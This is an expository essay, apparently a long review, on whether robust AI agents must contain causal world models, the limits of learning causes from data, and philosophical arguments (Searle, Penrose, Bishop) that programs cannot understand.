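A program with no regret must behave differently in the two stories when we make the third change, but the films alone do not determine which behaviour is right. A program trained only on them might still behave correctly, either by chance or because its designers built in the right assumption. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that adapting to new domains involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. If the training data and the built-in assumptions do not identify the causal structure, no learning method can guarantee low regret.

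Some regret makes the observer's estimates less precise, but they can still be useful. If the program's average score may fall short of the best possible by 0.1, its switch for hospital A could come anywhere between 0.75 and 0.92, and the observer would estimate the share of healthy patients at between 55% and 67%. For hospital B, the estimate would lie between 82% and 100%. Because these ranges do not overlap, the observer can still tell that the hospital matters. If the true shares were 60% and 62%, the observer would miss the effect. The method can therefore leave out weak causal links, but it does not add false ones.

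Richens and Everitt tested the method in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in average score between the two possible decisions, the method correctly identified which variable was the cause about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent was a simulation that calculated the best decision and chose at random whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. The test shows that the method tolerates imperfect agents, but it did not include a trained network.

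### What the theorem assumes

In the theorem, the agent knows which change has occurred. This assumption makes the conclusion stronger. Coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also necessary for the harder one. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients, so must know how it affects their diseases and symptoms.

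Requiring low regret under every change is much more demanding, because the changes include ones to every variable that matters, even those the agent never sees. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal model. The set of changes they consider also leaves out some that occur in practice, such as a new way of selecting which cases enter the data.

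The best policy must also depend on the conditions. If a treatment were free, harmless and sometimes helpful, a program could score perfectly in every hospital by giving it to everyone, without learning anything about disease. The theorem has rare exceptions, such as when a variable affects how widely the scores vary but not their average. The person recovering the model has to know how the score works and which variables to change.

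Lastly, the agent's decision must not alter the part of the world that determines its score. A diagnosis does not change whether the patient already has pneumonia, but a robot's actions change almost everything it deals with.

### Agents that change their surroundings

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed this last restriction. A workshop version of their work, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of a program that controls a garden sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. The program is rewarded if the grass is wet and penalized for using water. An observer who sees its decisions under enough changes can recover how the month affects rain.

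The workshop version works only if the agent chooses perfectly and the observer already knows the direct effects of the agent's decision, which here means how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. So the method recovers only the rest of the causal model.

Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the method to tasks with many steps by recovering the causal links within one step and from each step to the next. This works if the rules stay the same over time. If they change with the seasons, looking at only two consecutive days can mislead, since irrigation would seem to have no effect on soil moisture during the rainy season.

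Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered a different kind of versatility. Their agent stays in one environment, whose rules never change, but has to achieve many goals, some requiring several steps. They proved that an agent that is good enough at achieving such goals contains a model of its environment, in the sense that its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world can serve as its own model.

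Their proof also relies on switches between two options. For example, a robot might face a sticking door that opens on 80% of attempts. Before making 20 attempts, it must bet that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot will bet on "more" when k is 15 and on "at most" when k is 16. This switch shows that the door opens about 80% of the time.

If P is the true probability of an outcome, n the greatest number of steps in a goal, and δ now the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

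√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with a probability of 80% and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 19 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 6 points if it can handle goals of 101 steps. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best. The model the theorem guarantees is also narrower than the one in the 2024 result. It describes the effects of the agent's own actions under fixed rules, but not what would happen if something else changed those rules.

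The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. It also shows that less versatile agents contain a model, since goals that combine only two alternatives are enough for the proof.

### Agents that must work out what has changed

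In practice, an agent may not be told what has changed. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to infer their domain from experience. If two domains look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does well in both must have different memories at that point. They also proved that a memory good enough to predict the results of certain one-step test goals contains enough information to reconstruct approximately what each action would do.

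They tested this with small networks in a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is to reach either the upper or the lower end. In one of the two domains, the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent can only find out which domain it is in by trying a control. An agent that always committed to one arm would succeed half the time. The network without memory succeeded in only 19% of cases, often moving back and forth until time ran out. The three kinds of network with memory succeeded in 75% to 88%.

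Yamin and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a particular fact from a network's internal values, to detect whether the controls were swapped. When a network first reached the fork, the probe did no better than chance. After the network had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory, but still only half the time for the one without.

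They also trained a second small network to predict the next position from the contents of memory and the chosen action. At the fork, its predictions were wrong 17% of the time for one of the networks with memory, while always guessing the most common next position would have been wrong 46% of the time. For the network without memory, its predictions were no better than that guess. The hidden domain had only two possible values, so this is a demonstration of the idea rather than evidence about large systems.

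Engineers can instead supply the causal model and leave the agent to work out which domain it is in. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that tracks the probability of each combination of state and domain. The paper proves that a standard family of planning methods still applies. An experiment with several interacting agents in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) suggests that built-in causal knowledge helps when part of the scene is hidden or the layout changes. Adding the correct causal graph made no direct difference when the model could observe everything and had the same data.

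### What the theorem means for existing networks

Both sides of the dispute can use the 2024 theorem. Pearl's side can say that causal knowledge is necessary, because no agent can be robust to all these changes without it. Their opponents can reply that nobody needs to build it in, because the theorem holds for any robust agent, however its designers built or trained it. The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt say that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent will still fail if its data do not identify one.

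The theorem also reveals little about any particular network. It does not apply to the networks that missed disease in new hospitals, because they were not robust, but this does not prove that they had learned nothing about causes. A language model that performs well under many changes but not others may have part of a causal model, and the theorem does not identify which part.

The theorem also does not show how a robust agent reaches its decisions. An enormous table that listed the best decision for every possible change would satisfy it, because an observer could recover the causal probabilities from the table. So the theorem does not quite establish that the agent understands, in the sense of deriving its answers from a model. Such a table would be impossibly large, like the list of answers that Pearl and Mackenzie ruled out, but that is a separate argument about memory, not part of the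 proof.

To find out what an existing network has learned, researchers could run the proof as an experiment. They would give the network descriptions of known changes, blend those changes, record where its decisions switch, and compare the causal model those switches imply with the results of real interventions. Language models suit this test because testers can describe a change in words. An ordinary X-ray classifier has no input for such a description, so testers could only alter the images and see how its answers changed.

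Researchers could also examine the network's internal values. A probe shows that a network contains some information but not that the network uses it, so they would also have to edit the information and see whether the output changes. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board among its internal values and altered it, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when the new position could not have occurred in training. They knew exactly what a correct model of the board would contain, whereas researchers studying a hospital network would first have to decide which causes to look for.

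## The view that causal methods need knowledge the data cannot give

Researchers who look for a causal model inside a hospital's neural network must already know some of the causes. Sceptics think that every causal method has this problem. On their view, replacing a neural network with a causal model exchanges the risk that new data will differ from the training data for the risk that someone has drawn the causal graph incorrectly.

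### Data that fit either direction

Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each 1 half the time and agree 80% of the time. We then set X to 1 in every case. If X causes Y, Y will be 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, which will still be 1 with probability 0.5. But when we only observe X and Y, both models predict the same frequencies, so collecting more records would not help us choose between them.

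A network that predicts Y from X would be right 80% of the time in either case. Loftus (2024), in *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, points out that a predictive model can be equally accurate whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and that the direction starts to matter when someone wants to change Y.

With three or more variables, the data can determine the direction of some arrows. In the graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y, X and Y vary together, but among cases with the same value of Z, knowing X tells us nothing more about Y. Tests for such independences therefore cannot distinguish these three graphs. The graph X → Z ← Y produces a different pattern. For example, an allergy and an infection may be unrelated in the population but both cause coughing. Among people who cough, those without the allergy are then more likely to have the infection. *Conditional Independence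 Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that none of the other three graphs can produce this pattern, so the data reveal both arrows.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. In the invented hospitals, the hospital determines the marker and affects who has pneumonia, which causes the shadow. If technicians occasionally print the wrong marker, the films and hospital records together fit four graphs. We can dismiss the one in which the marker determines the hospital, because the patient arrives before anyone prints a marker. A graph in which pneumonia influences the choice of hospital is more plausible, since hospital A might have a chest unit. Under that graph, sending everyone to hospital A would leave the pneumonia rate at 25%, whereas in the original model it would rise to 40%. Even Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who think ordinary probability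 is enough for causal reasoning, accept that no statistical test on observed data can distinguish between graphs in the same class, however much data there is.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies a family of models with n yes-or-no variables. Even someone with unlimited observational data from such a model may need extra information to specify the effects of every intervention. The number of extra bits can grow in proportion to n², so doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the missing information.

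Stronger assumptions can determine the direction of more causal arrows. Suppose X is the roll of a die and Y is that roll plus 1 if a coin lands heads. For every value of X, the difference between Y and X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the other direction, the uncertainty about X depends on the value of Y. If Y is 7, then X must be 6, but if Y is 4, then X could be 3 or 4. Someone who assumes that the effect equals the cause plus independent noise can therefore tell that X is the cause. This method fails if the relation is linear and all the random variation follows a bell curve, because both directions then fit the assumption equally well.

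Methods that infer arrows from independences usually also assume faithfulness, which means that no two influences cancel out exactly. Exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence if the influences had arbitrary strengths, but people design some systems to produce it. A good thermostat runs the furnace harder on cold days and keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the records show no relation between the furnace and the room's temperature. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would conclude that the furnace does not heat the room.

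### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, no level of Pearl's ladder collapses into the one below it. A level collapses if every model that matches the original model on all questions at the lower level, such as every probability we could estimate by watching, also matches it on all questions at the higher level. "Almost every" means that if we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero.

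The exceptions occur only at the top level, that of counterfactual questions. For instance, if X is a coin toss and Y copies X, experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question. Observations alone never determine the effects of all actions, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but predicts a different effect for some action.

One of their examples shows how different causal explanations can fit the same data. Half of the patients take a drug, and the recovery rate is 50% with or without it. The drug could have no effect, but the data would look the same if a quarter of all patients would recover only with the drug and never took it. In that case, giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

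The theorem concerns whole levels, so particular causal questions may still be answerable. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, because observations combined with partial knowledge of the graph are often enough. They connect the theorem to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "no causes-in, no causes-out". Pearl had stated the principle informally in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), writing that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl uses this to argue against networks trained on passive data. Sceptics reply that it applies equally to causal methods, which get their extra information from the person who supplies the graph.

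*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to high-level variables built from low-level ones, so describing the world in terms of objects rather than pixels, for example, doesn't avoid the problem.

Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that any assumption strong enough to let us infer counterfactuals from experiments in general is also unverifiable, even if we know the order in which the variables occur. An assumption is verifiable if, whenever it is true, enough data would confirm it with as small a risk of error as we like. Data can still refute some unverifiable assumptions.

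### Causes that nobody recorded

A hidden confounder makes the two-variable example much less certain. X was 1 in half the cases, and Y was 1 in 80% of those, which adds 0.4 to the probability of Y under do(X=1). In the other half X was 0, so nobody has seen what Y would have been with X at 1. If some unrecorded factor influences both variables, Y might have been 1 in anywhere from none to all of those cases. The probability of Y under do(X=1) therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.9. By the same reasoning, it lies between 0.1 and 0.6 under do(X=0). Changing X from 0 to 1 could raise the chance of Y by as much as 80 percentage points or lower it by as much as 20.

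Causal knowledge can sometimes correct for a hidden confounder. In the invented drug population of Bareinboim and colleagues, the records omit patients' natural resistance to the disease but include their blood pressure, which is all that the doctors consider when prescribing. Among patients with the same blood pressure, those who get the drug are no more resistant than those who do not. An analyst can therefore adjust for blood pressure, just as the aspirin calculation adjusted for the severity of headaches, and get the correct survival rates even though the raw records make a harmful drug look helpful.

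If the doctors had also noticed signs of resistance at the bedside and left them out of the notes, the same calculation could give wrong answers, and nothing in the records would reveal the mistake.

### Finding the variables in pixels

In all these examples, someone has already chosen the variables. An X-ray network receives the brightness of each pixel, and a graph of arrows between pixels would be of little use to a doctor. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the hidden causal variables and the arrows between them from data such as pixels or words.

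Without further assumptions, a learner cannot recover the hidden variables from the data, even when those variables are unrelated. Suppose two independent quantities, disease severity and scanner brightness, produce every film, and each follows the same bell curve. Their sum and difference are then also independent and follow bell curves. A learner could treat the sum and difference as the basic variables and reproduce every film equally well. But a change of scanner, which alters one true variable, would alter both learned ones, so the learned variables would be useless for describing that change.

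Researchers therefore prove that a method recovers the variables under stated conditions, apart from harmless differences. According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), they usually aim to match each learned variable to one true variable, though the order and scale may differ. A weaker aim is to recover groups of variables, for example by separating everything about the patient from everything about the scanner.

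Many theorems do this by using data from several domains and restricting how the domains differ. Some require each change to affect only one hidden variable, or to cut that variable off from its usual causes. Others assume that the observations are simple functions of the hidden variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) drops several of these conditions. The changes between domains can be partial, affect several variables at once, and have unknown targets. The observations can be any smooth function of the hidden variables that loses no information.

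In return, they assume that the causal graph is the same in every domain, that each hidden variable equals a function of its causes plus bell-curve noise (or a somewhat more general version), and that the domains differ in enough ways. For five hidden variables linked in a chain, one of the conditions alone requires 15 suitably different domains. The recovered variables may still be mixed with some of their direct causes. Ng and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations.

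In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three earlier causal representation learning methods on real equipment. They built a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. The hidden causes were the five control settings, three for colour and two for the filters' angles. An ordinary network trained with the correct settings could read all five from the pictures, so the pictures contained the information needed to recover them.

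None of the three methods recovered the settings consistently. One method's variables had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true settings, and five runs gave very different graphs. The correlation rose to 0.891 on simulated pictures without noise, which suggests that the method failed because it assumed noise-free pictures. A second method recovered the colours from one combination of camera and sensor data but could not recover the filters' angles. The third failed on both real and simulated data.

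The latter two methods did about as badly in the simulation, so their trouble may lie in training rather than in false assumptions. The researchers also chose the causal relations between the settings, so the test could not show whether the methods' assumptions about hidden causes hold in nature. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that scores in this field can mislead, since the correlation score can reach 0.97 for a method that has not separated the variables at all if the true variables are correlated with each other.

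Methods of this kind also usually require the user to know in advance how the label is causally related to the inputs. If the disease causes the picture, then among patients with the same diagnosis, a good feature should have the same distribution in every hospital. If the inputs cause the label, the probability of the label given the feature should be the same in every hospital. A method that enforces the wrong condition discards useful information. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, relax this requirement. They consider three possible causal structures, each with its own condition, and favour the one whose condition the network can come closest to satisfying while still predicting well.

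The method works fairly well when one of the three conditions holds. On five benchmarks that Behnam and Wang built from published causal graphs, it chose correctly in 75% to 95% of runs. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, none of the conditions held exactly. The method selected a structure in which the label causes the picture when they held out the paintings or the sketches, but one with that arrow reversed when they held out the photographs or the cartoons. The direction of causation is unlikely to depend on which style is missing from the training set, and Behnam and Wang describe each choice only as the closest match.

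In another test, colour was a misleading cue for sorting digits into two classes. Their method scored 45.2%, which was better than ordinary training (27.2%) but worse than guessing (50%). They had also used accuracy in the test domain to decide how strictly to enforce the condition, which nobody could do for a hospital that has not sent labelled films.

### Causes that work differently elsewhere

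Even a causal relation that an experiment has established may not hold elsewhere. From 1985 to 1989, Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to small classes of about 15 or ordinary classes of about 22. *Does a successful experiment lead to successful policy?* describes this as one of the most famous randomised experiments in policy history. The small classes raised test scores by nearly 0.2 standard deviations, and random assignment ruled out reverse causation and confounding.

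California began a similar programme in 1996, limiting classes to 20 pupils when the average was 29. *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) puts the cost at more than $1 billion a year. An official evaluation found the evidence for any gain inconclusive.

Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss this case in their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*. They argue that a cause produces its effect only together with other conditions, which they call support factors. Smaller classes need extra rooms and extra qualified teachers, and California needed both at once across the whole state. Schools hired many inexperienced teachers and took over space used for other things. The teachers' inexperience could cancel most of the benefit. For example, if small classes raised every pupil's score by 4 points, but 30% of pupils got a new teacher whose inexperience lowered their scores by 10, the average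 gain would be only 1 point.

A causal graph could have an arrow from class size to test scores in both states and still mislead policymakers, because the equation behind the arrow differs between them. Pearl's side can answer that the graph left out a variable, and that the equation might be the same in both states if the graph included teachers' experience. That would work, but someone has to know beforehand that teachers' experience matters. It would also help to know why small classes work. The economist Edward Lazear suggested that they have fewer disruptions, according to Connect Savannah, a regional newspaper. If he is right, shrinking a class of well-behaved pupils would achieve little.

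California is weaker evidence for Cartwright's view than it first appears. Its range of class sizes was different from Tennessee's, and almost every school took part, which left few for comparison. The inconclusive evidence is also compatible with a real gain. Tennessee's follow-up raises a separate difficulty, because giving a district money to reduce class sizes is a different intervention from setting them, even if policymakers use the same name for both. The state set aside $5 million to reduce class sizes in its 17 poorest districts, and researchers later found no evidence that scores rose. They also doubted whether the districts had reduced class sizes at all.

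### What experiments and other domains can settle

Supporters of causal methods agree that passive data from one place are not enough, but point out that researchers can also run experiments. In the two-variable example, setting X by coin toss a few hundred times would show whether Y changes in response. Randomisation also breaks the link between X and any hidden confounder, because the confounder does not affect the coin toss.

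Data from a second domain can help without an experiment. Suppose X is now 1 in 90% of cases instead of 50%, and Y is still 1 in 80% of the cases where X is 1 and in 20% of the others. If X causes Y, only the frequency of X has changed. If Y causes X, three things have changed: the frequency of Y has risen from 50% to 74%, and the chance that X is 1 has risen from 80% to 97% when Y is 1 and from 20% to 69% when Y is 0. The hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues, that a change usually alters only a few mechanisms, favours the first explanation.

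That hypothesis is itself an assumption about the world, and sometimes several mechanisms change at once. More domains make such coincidences less likely, but *Beyond identifiability* (2026) notes the cost of collecting them. Many experiments are also impossible or unethical, and the results of even a good one apply only to the place where it was run, as the case of California's schools shows. The reply therefore shows that the missing knowledge often exists and that people can sometimes get it easily, but not that a method could do without it.

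### Assumptions that people can criticise

The other reply is that networks also depend on assumptions, which usually go unstated. Anyone who uses an X-ray network in a new hospital is assuming that the relation between X-rays and diagnoses is the same there. A causal graph at least shows which relations its author expects to stay the same. Software can also use the graph to report when a question can't be answered from the given assumptions and data (Bareinboim, 2025), whereas an ordinary network gives an answer either way.

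Loftus develops this reply furthest. He proposes checking any argument against causal models by asking whether it applies equally to a predictive model with the same variables. The complaint that a model fails when its assumptions are false applies to both, so it gives no reason to prefer the network. He also argues that causal models are easier to refute, which he counts as an advantage. If someone changes X in an experiment and Y stays the same, the result is evidence against the claim that X causes Y, but a model that only predicts Y from X may not need to change.

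People draw causal conclusions even when they leave out causal assumptions. Loftus cites a review of 1,170 articles in leading health journals, none of them reporting a randomised trial. Few of the articles declared an interest in causal effects, yet 60.3% of their discussion sections recommended some action. Loftus also suggests that researchers often choose predictive models to avoid responsibility, but admits he has no evidence for this.

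Stating causal assumptions openly is useful only to the extent that someone can judge them. A doctor can say whether her colleagues prescribe by blood pressure alone, but she can't judge whether the hidden variables behind a million pixels have normally distributed noise, the kind of assumption causal representation learning needs. There are also some causal assumptions that no experiment can test. Loftus accepts this, and asks researchers to treat such assumptions with caution and to say plainly which conclusions depend on them.

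Tests such as swapping the markers can reveal some of a network's assumptions too. Loftus also concedes that an algorithm built on specific assumptions can break down when conditions change, and that causal methods are harder to automate because they need knowledge of each task. Stating assumptions explicitly makes an error easier to find and correct, but until someone finds it, a wrong graph is no safer for a patient than a network that relies on the marker.

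## The view that no computer program understands

Supporters and critics of causal methods disagree about where causal knowledge should come from, but most agree that machines would benefit from it. Bishop thinks adding it does not address the real problem. Pearl blames the lack of a causal model when a self-driving car crashes or a chatbot turns abusive. Bishop argues that such failures happen because computation cannot produce understanding of anything, and that a program reasoning about causes therefore understands no more than one matching patterns. He uses "understanding" in its most demanding sense, conscious grasp.

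He makes three arguments, two of which philosophers had already debated for decades. All three are a priori, meaning they depend on reasoning rather than on tests of particular systems. If they work, they apply to neural networks, causal models and any future program.

### The Chinese room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could also answer such questions, using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers believed the programs literally understood the stories.

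Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He follows a rule book in English to work out which symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story, some questions and information about restaurants, and the symbols he hands back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running these rules as a program would do, yet he does not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

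Bishop sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
2. Programs only handle symbols by their form.
3. Minds have thoughts with meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to make a mind.

The room supports the first step, whether or not the rule book contains a causal model.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rule book and notes does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

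But a part can have abilities that the whole person lacks, or at least cannot report. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, compares the room to a computer that runs two programs at once. The man's brain and the marks on the paper have different causal organisations, so Chalmers would expect two minds, and the man could speak only for his own. Searle had considered a version of this idea and thought it absurd, because the supposed Chinese mind would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", while the English speaker knows that the stories are about hamburgers.

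That answer assumes what Searle needs to prove, since defenders of the systems reply hold that the Chinese system knows more than this. Searle makes the same complaint about them, because their only reason for supposing that a second mind exists is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. The man's ignorance does not settle whether he is hosting a second mind, because he would be equally ignorant either way.

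Bishop tries to strengthen Searle's argument with the example of a joke. If someone tells Searle a joke in Chinese, he may return a suitable reply but won't find it funny, whereas the same joke in English may make him laugh. Bishop concludes that understanding includes an experience, and he quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who wrote that it feels like something to know or mean something. A defender of the systems reply would say that the Chinese joke was told to the whole system, of which Searle is only a part.

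### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of formal rules that a machine could apply can prove every true statement of elementary arithmetic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see the truth of a statement that a given machine of this kind cannot prove, so no such machine is a complete model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books.

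Bishop presents a version of Penrose's that concerns computations that never stop. For example, a program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever, and we can prove that it will. Number all the computations that take one whole number as input C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Now suppose that a procedure A combines every method that mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. Given p and n, A stops only when it has established that Cₚ(n) never does. The argument then runs as follows:

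1. If A(p, n) stops, then Cₚ(n) never stops, because A is sound, meaning that it makes no mistakes.
2. When p and n are the same number, A needs only one input, so it is itself somewhere on the list. Call its position k, so that A(n, n) is the same computation as Cₖ(n).
3. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) is the same computation as Cₖ(k), so by the first step, if Cₖ(k) stops, it never stops.
4. This is a contradiction unless Cₖ(k) never stops. But then A(k, k) never stops either, so A never establishes this fact.

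We have just worked out something that A cannot establish, although A was supposed to contain all our methods. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use any procedure they could know to be sound.

But we know that Cₖ(k) never stops only if we know that A is sound. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if a sound formal system captured our reasoning, we should expect to be unable to see that it was sound. We could prove only that its unprovable statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system could prove that too. The system might also be as complicated as a brain, which nobody could check by inspection. Paul Benacerraf raised the related worry in 1967 that our own system might be too complex for us ever to construct the statement it cannot prove.

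Lucas and Penrose respond to both worries. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports Lucas's view that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help construct the statement. He accepts that people contradict themselves but calls these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies", since people usually give them up when they notice them. Penrose (1996) likewise argues that mathematicians can correct their errors by comparing them with an ideal standard. He also finds it far-fetched that evolution would have produced a sound procedure too complex for us to recognise as sound, because our ancestors' survival did not depend on advanced mathematics. This makes such a procedure seem less likely but does not rule it out.

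Penrose has another argument that tries to avoid the difficulty. Suppose I am a formal system F, in the sense that F captures all my mathematical reasoning. Since I trust my reasoning, I must accept that F is sound, and that F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound too. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. But if I were F, F′ would capture everything I could see by assuming that I am F, so I cannot be F.

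Chalmers took this argument more seriously, but thought Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption. A reasoner that is certain its own reasoning is consistent will run into a contradiction even if it is not a machine. Such a reasoner might consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If it believed the sentence, it would believe both that it believed it and that it did not. It is certain that it never contradicts itself, so it concludes that it does not believe the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so the reasoner now believes it. Penrose replied that he had limited his argument to statements that a particular computation never stops, which excludes sentences like this one.

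Logicians have since examined the argument formally, and their results are mostly unfavourable to it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a system that can express the argument and judged two of the argument's steps illegitimate. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends those steps but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument.

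*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* describes Gödel's own, weaker conclusion that either no machine can match the mathematics of an idealised human mind, or some mathematical truths are beyond even that mind. Bishop does not defend the argument in detail. He notes that critics still disagree about where the fallacy lies, but their disagreement is little reason to think that there is no fallacy.

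### Dancing with pixies

Bishop's third argument, which he calls "dancing with pixies", is about conscious experience and adapts an idea that Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Alan Turing described a machine with a single arm that moves at each tick of a clock from 12 o'clock to 4, then to 8, then back to 12, unless a brake holds it still. A digital counter, like a car's mileage counter, only counts upwards. If we know in advance when the brake will be on, we can write a table that translates every reading of the counter into a position of the arm.

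| Counter reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, if the brake is never on | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Arm, if the brake is on for the first tick | 12 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Every real computer has a finite memory, so in principle it is a large finite-state machine. Suppose a program gives a robot experiences, and we record everything the robot's sensors receive for a few minutes. With a long enough table matching its states to those of the robot's computer, a counter will go through the same series of states. A rock will too, because its exact physical state keeps changing and never repeats. If going through those states produced the robot's experience, the rock must have had the same experience. Bishop says we must either accept that experience is everywhere, a view called panpsychism, or deny that running a program can produce it. He finds panpsychism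 implausible, so he denies that programs produce experience.

Chalmers had already answered Putnam's version, which Ron Chrisley had criticised the year before. According to Chalmers, a system runs a program only if it would still have gone through the right states if things had been different. If someone puts the brake on at the third tick, Turing's arm stops, but the counter carries on.

Chalmers concedes to Putnam that a system containing a clock and a dial, a part that stays wherever it is set, can count as running every simple machine that takes no input. To rule out such cases, Chalmers describes a program's state as a set of many separate parts that affect one another, as the cells in a brain do. A system that falsely counted as running the program would then have to record its whole history in every part. With only three parts, these records would triple in length at each step and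 be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. No real object could do this, though Chalmers admits that his definition does not strictly exclude an imaginary one that could.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied with a robot that is looking at a red square. Suppose we delete, one by one, the branches of its program that it will not use on this occasion, until only a fixed sequence of steps remains. If Chalmers is right that unused possibilities matter, the robot's experience of red must change at some point, even though we removed only instructions it was never going to carry out. The robot's sensitivity to its surroundings cannot be what matters either, because if its camera cable broke and the memory kept supplying a red square, the program would run exactly as before, presumably with the same experience.

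This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks that experience depends only on which program is running. Chalmers mentions a similar argument by Tim Maudlin and says that it needs a detailed treatment. But the deletions leave a computer with a very simple program, in which each state still causes the next through the working of the computer's parts. The rock, by contrast, matches the program only through a table, and whoever writes the table must first find out what the program does. Bishop thinks that this makes no difference, since the same computation can run on any hardware, whereas Chalmers denies that the rock is performing the computation.

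The argument also bears on understanding only if understanding requires experience. Someone who takes understanding to be reliable use, or having a model, could accept the whole argument and still say that a program understands pneumonia.

### Whether a lack of understanding explains errors

Bishop uses his view to explain why AI makes mistakes, but the Chinese room argument cannot support that explanation. Searle stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. If his argument works, a program can understand nothing and still never make a mistake.

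Suppose Searle works at the two invented hospitals. He receives the brightness values of each film as a column of numbers, and a rule book tells him which of two symbols to write down. He doesn't know that one symbol means pneumonia and the other means no pneumonia. One edition of the book uses the shadow and the marker, and another uses only the shadow. When the hospitals' pneumonia rates reverse, his accuracy falls with the first edition and stays the same with the second. He understands nothing in either case, so his lack of understanding cannot explain why only the edition that uses the marker is brittle.

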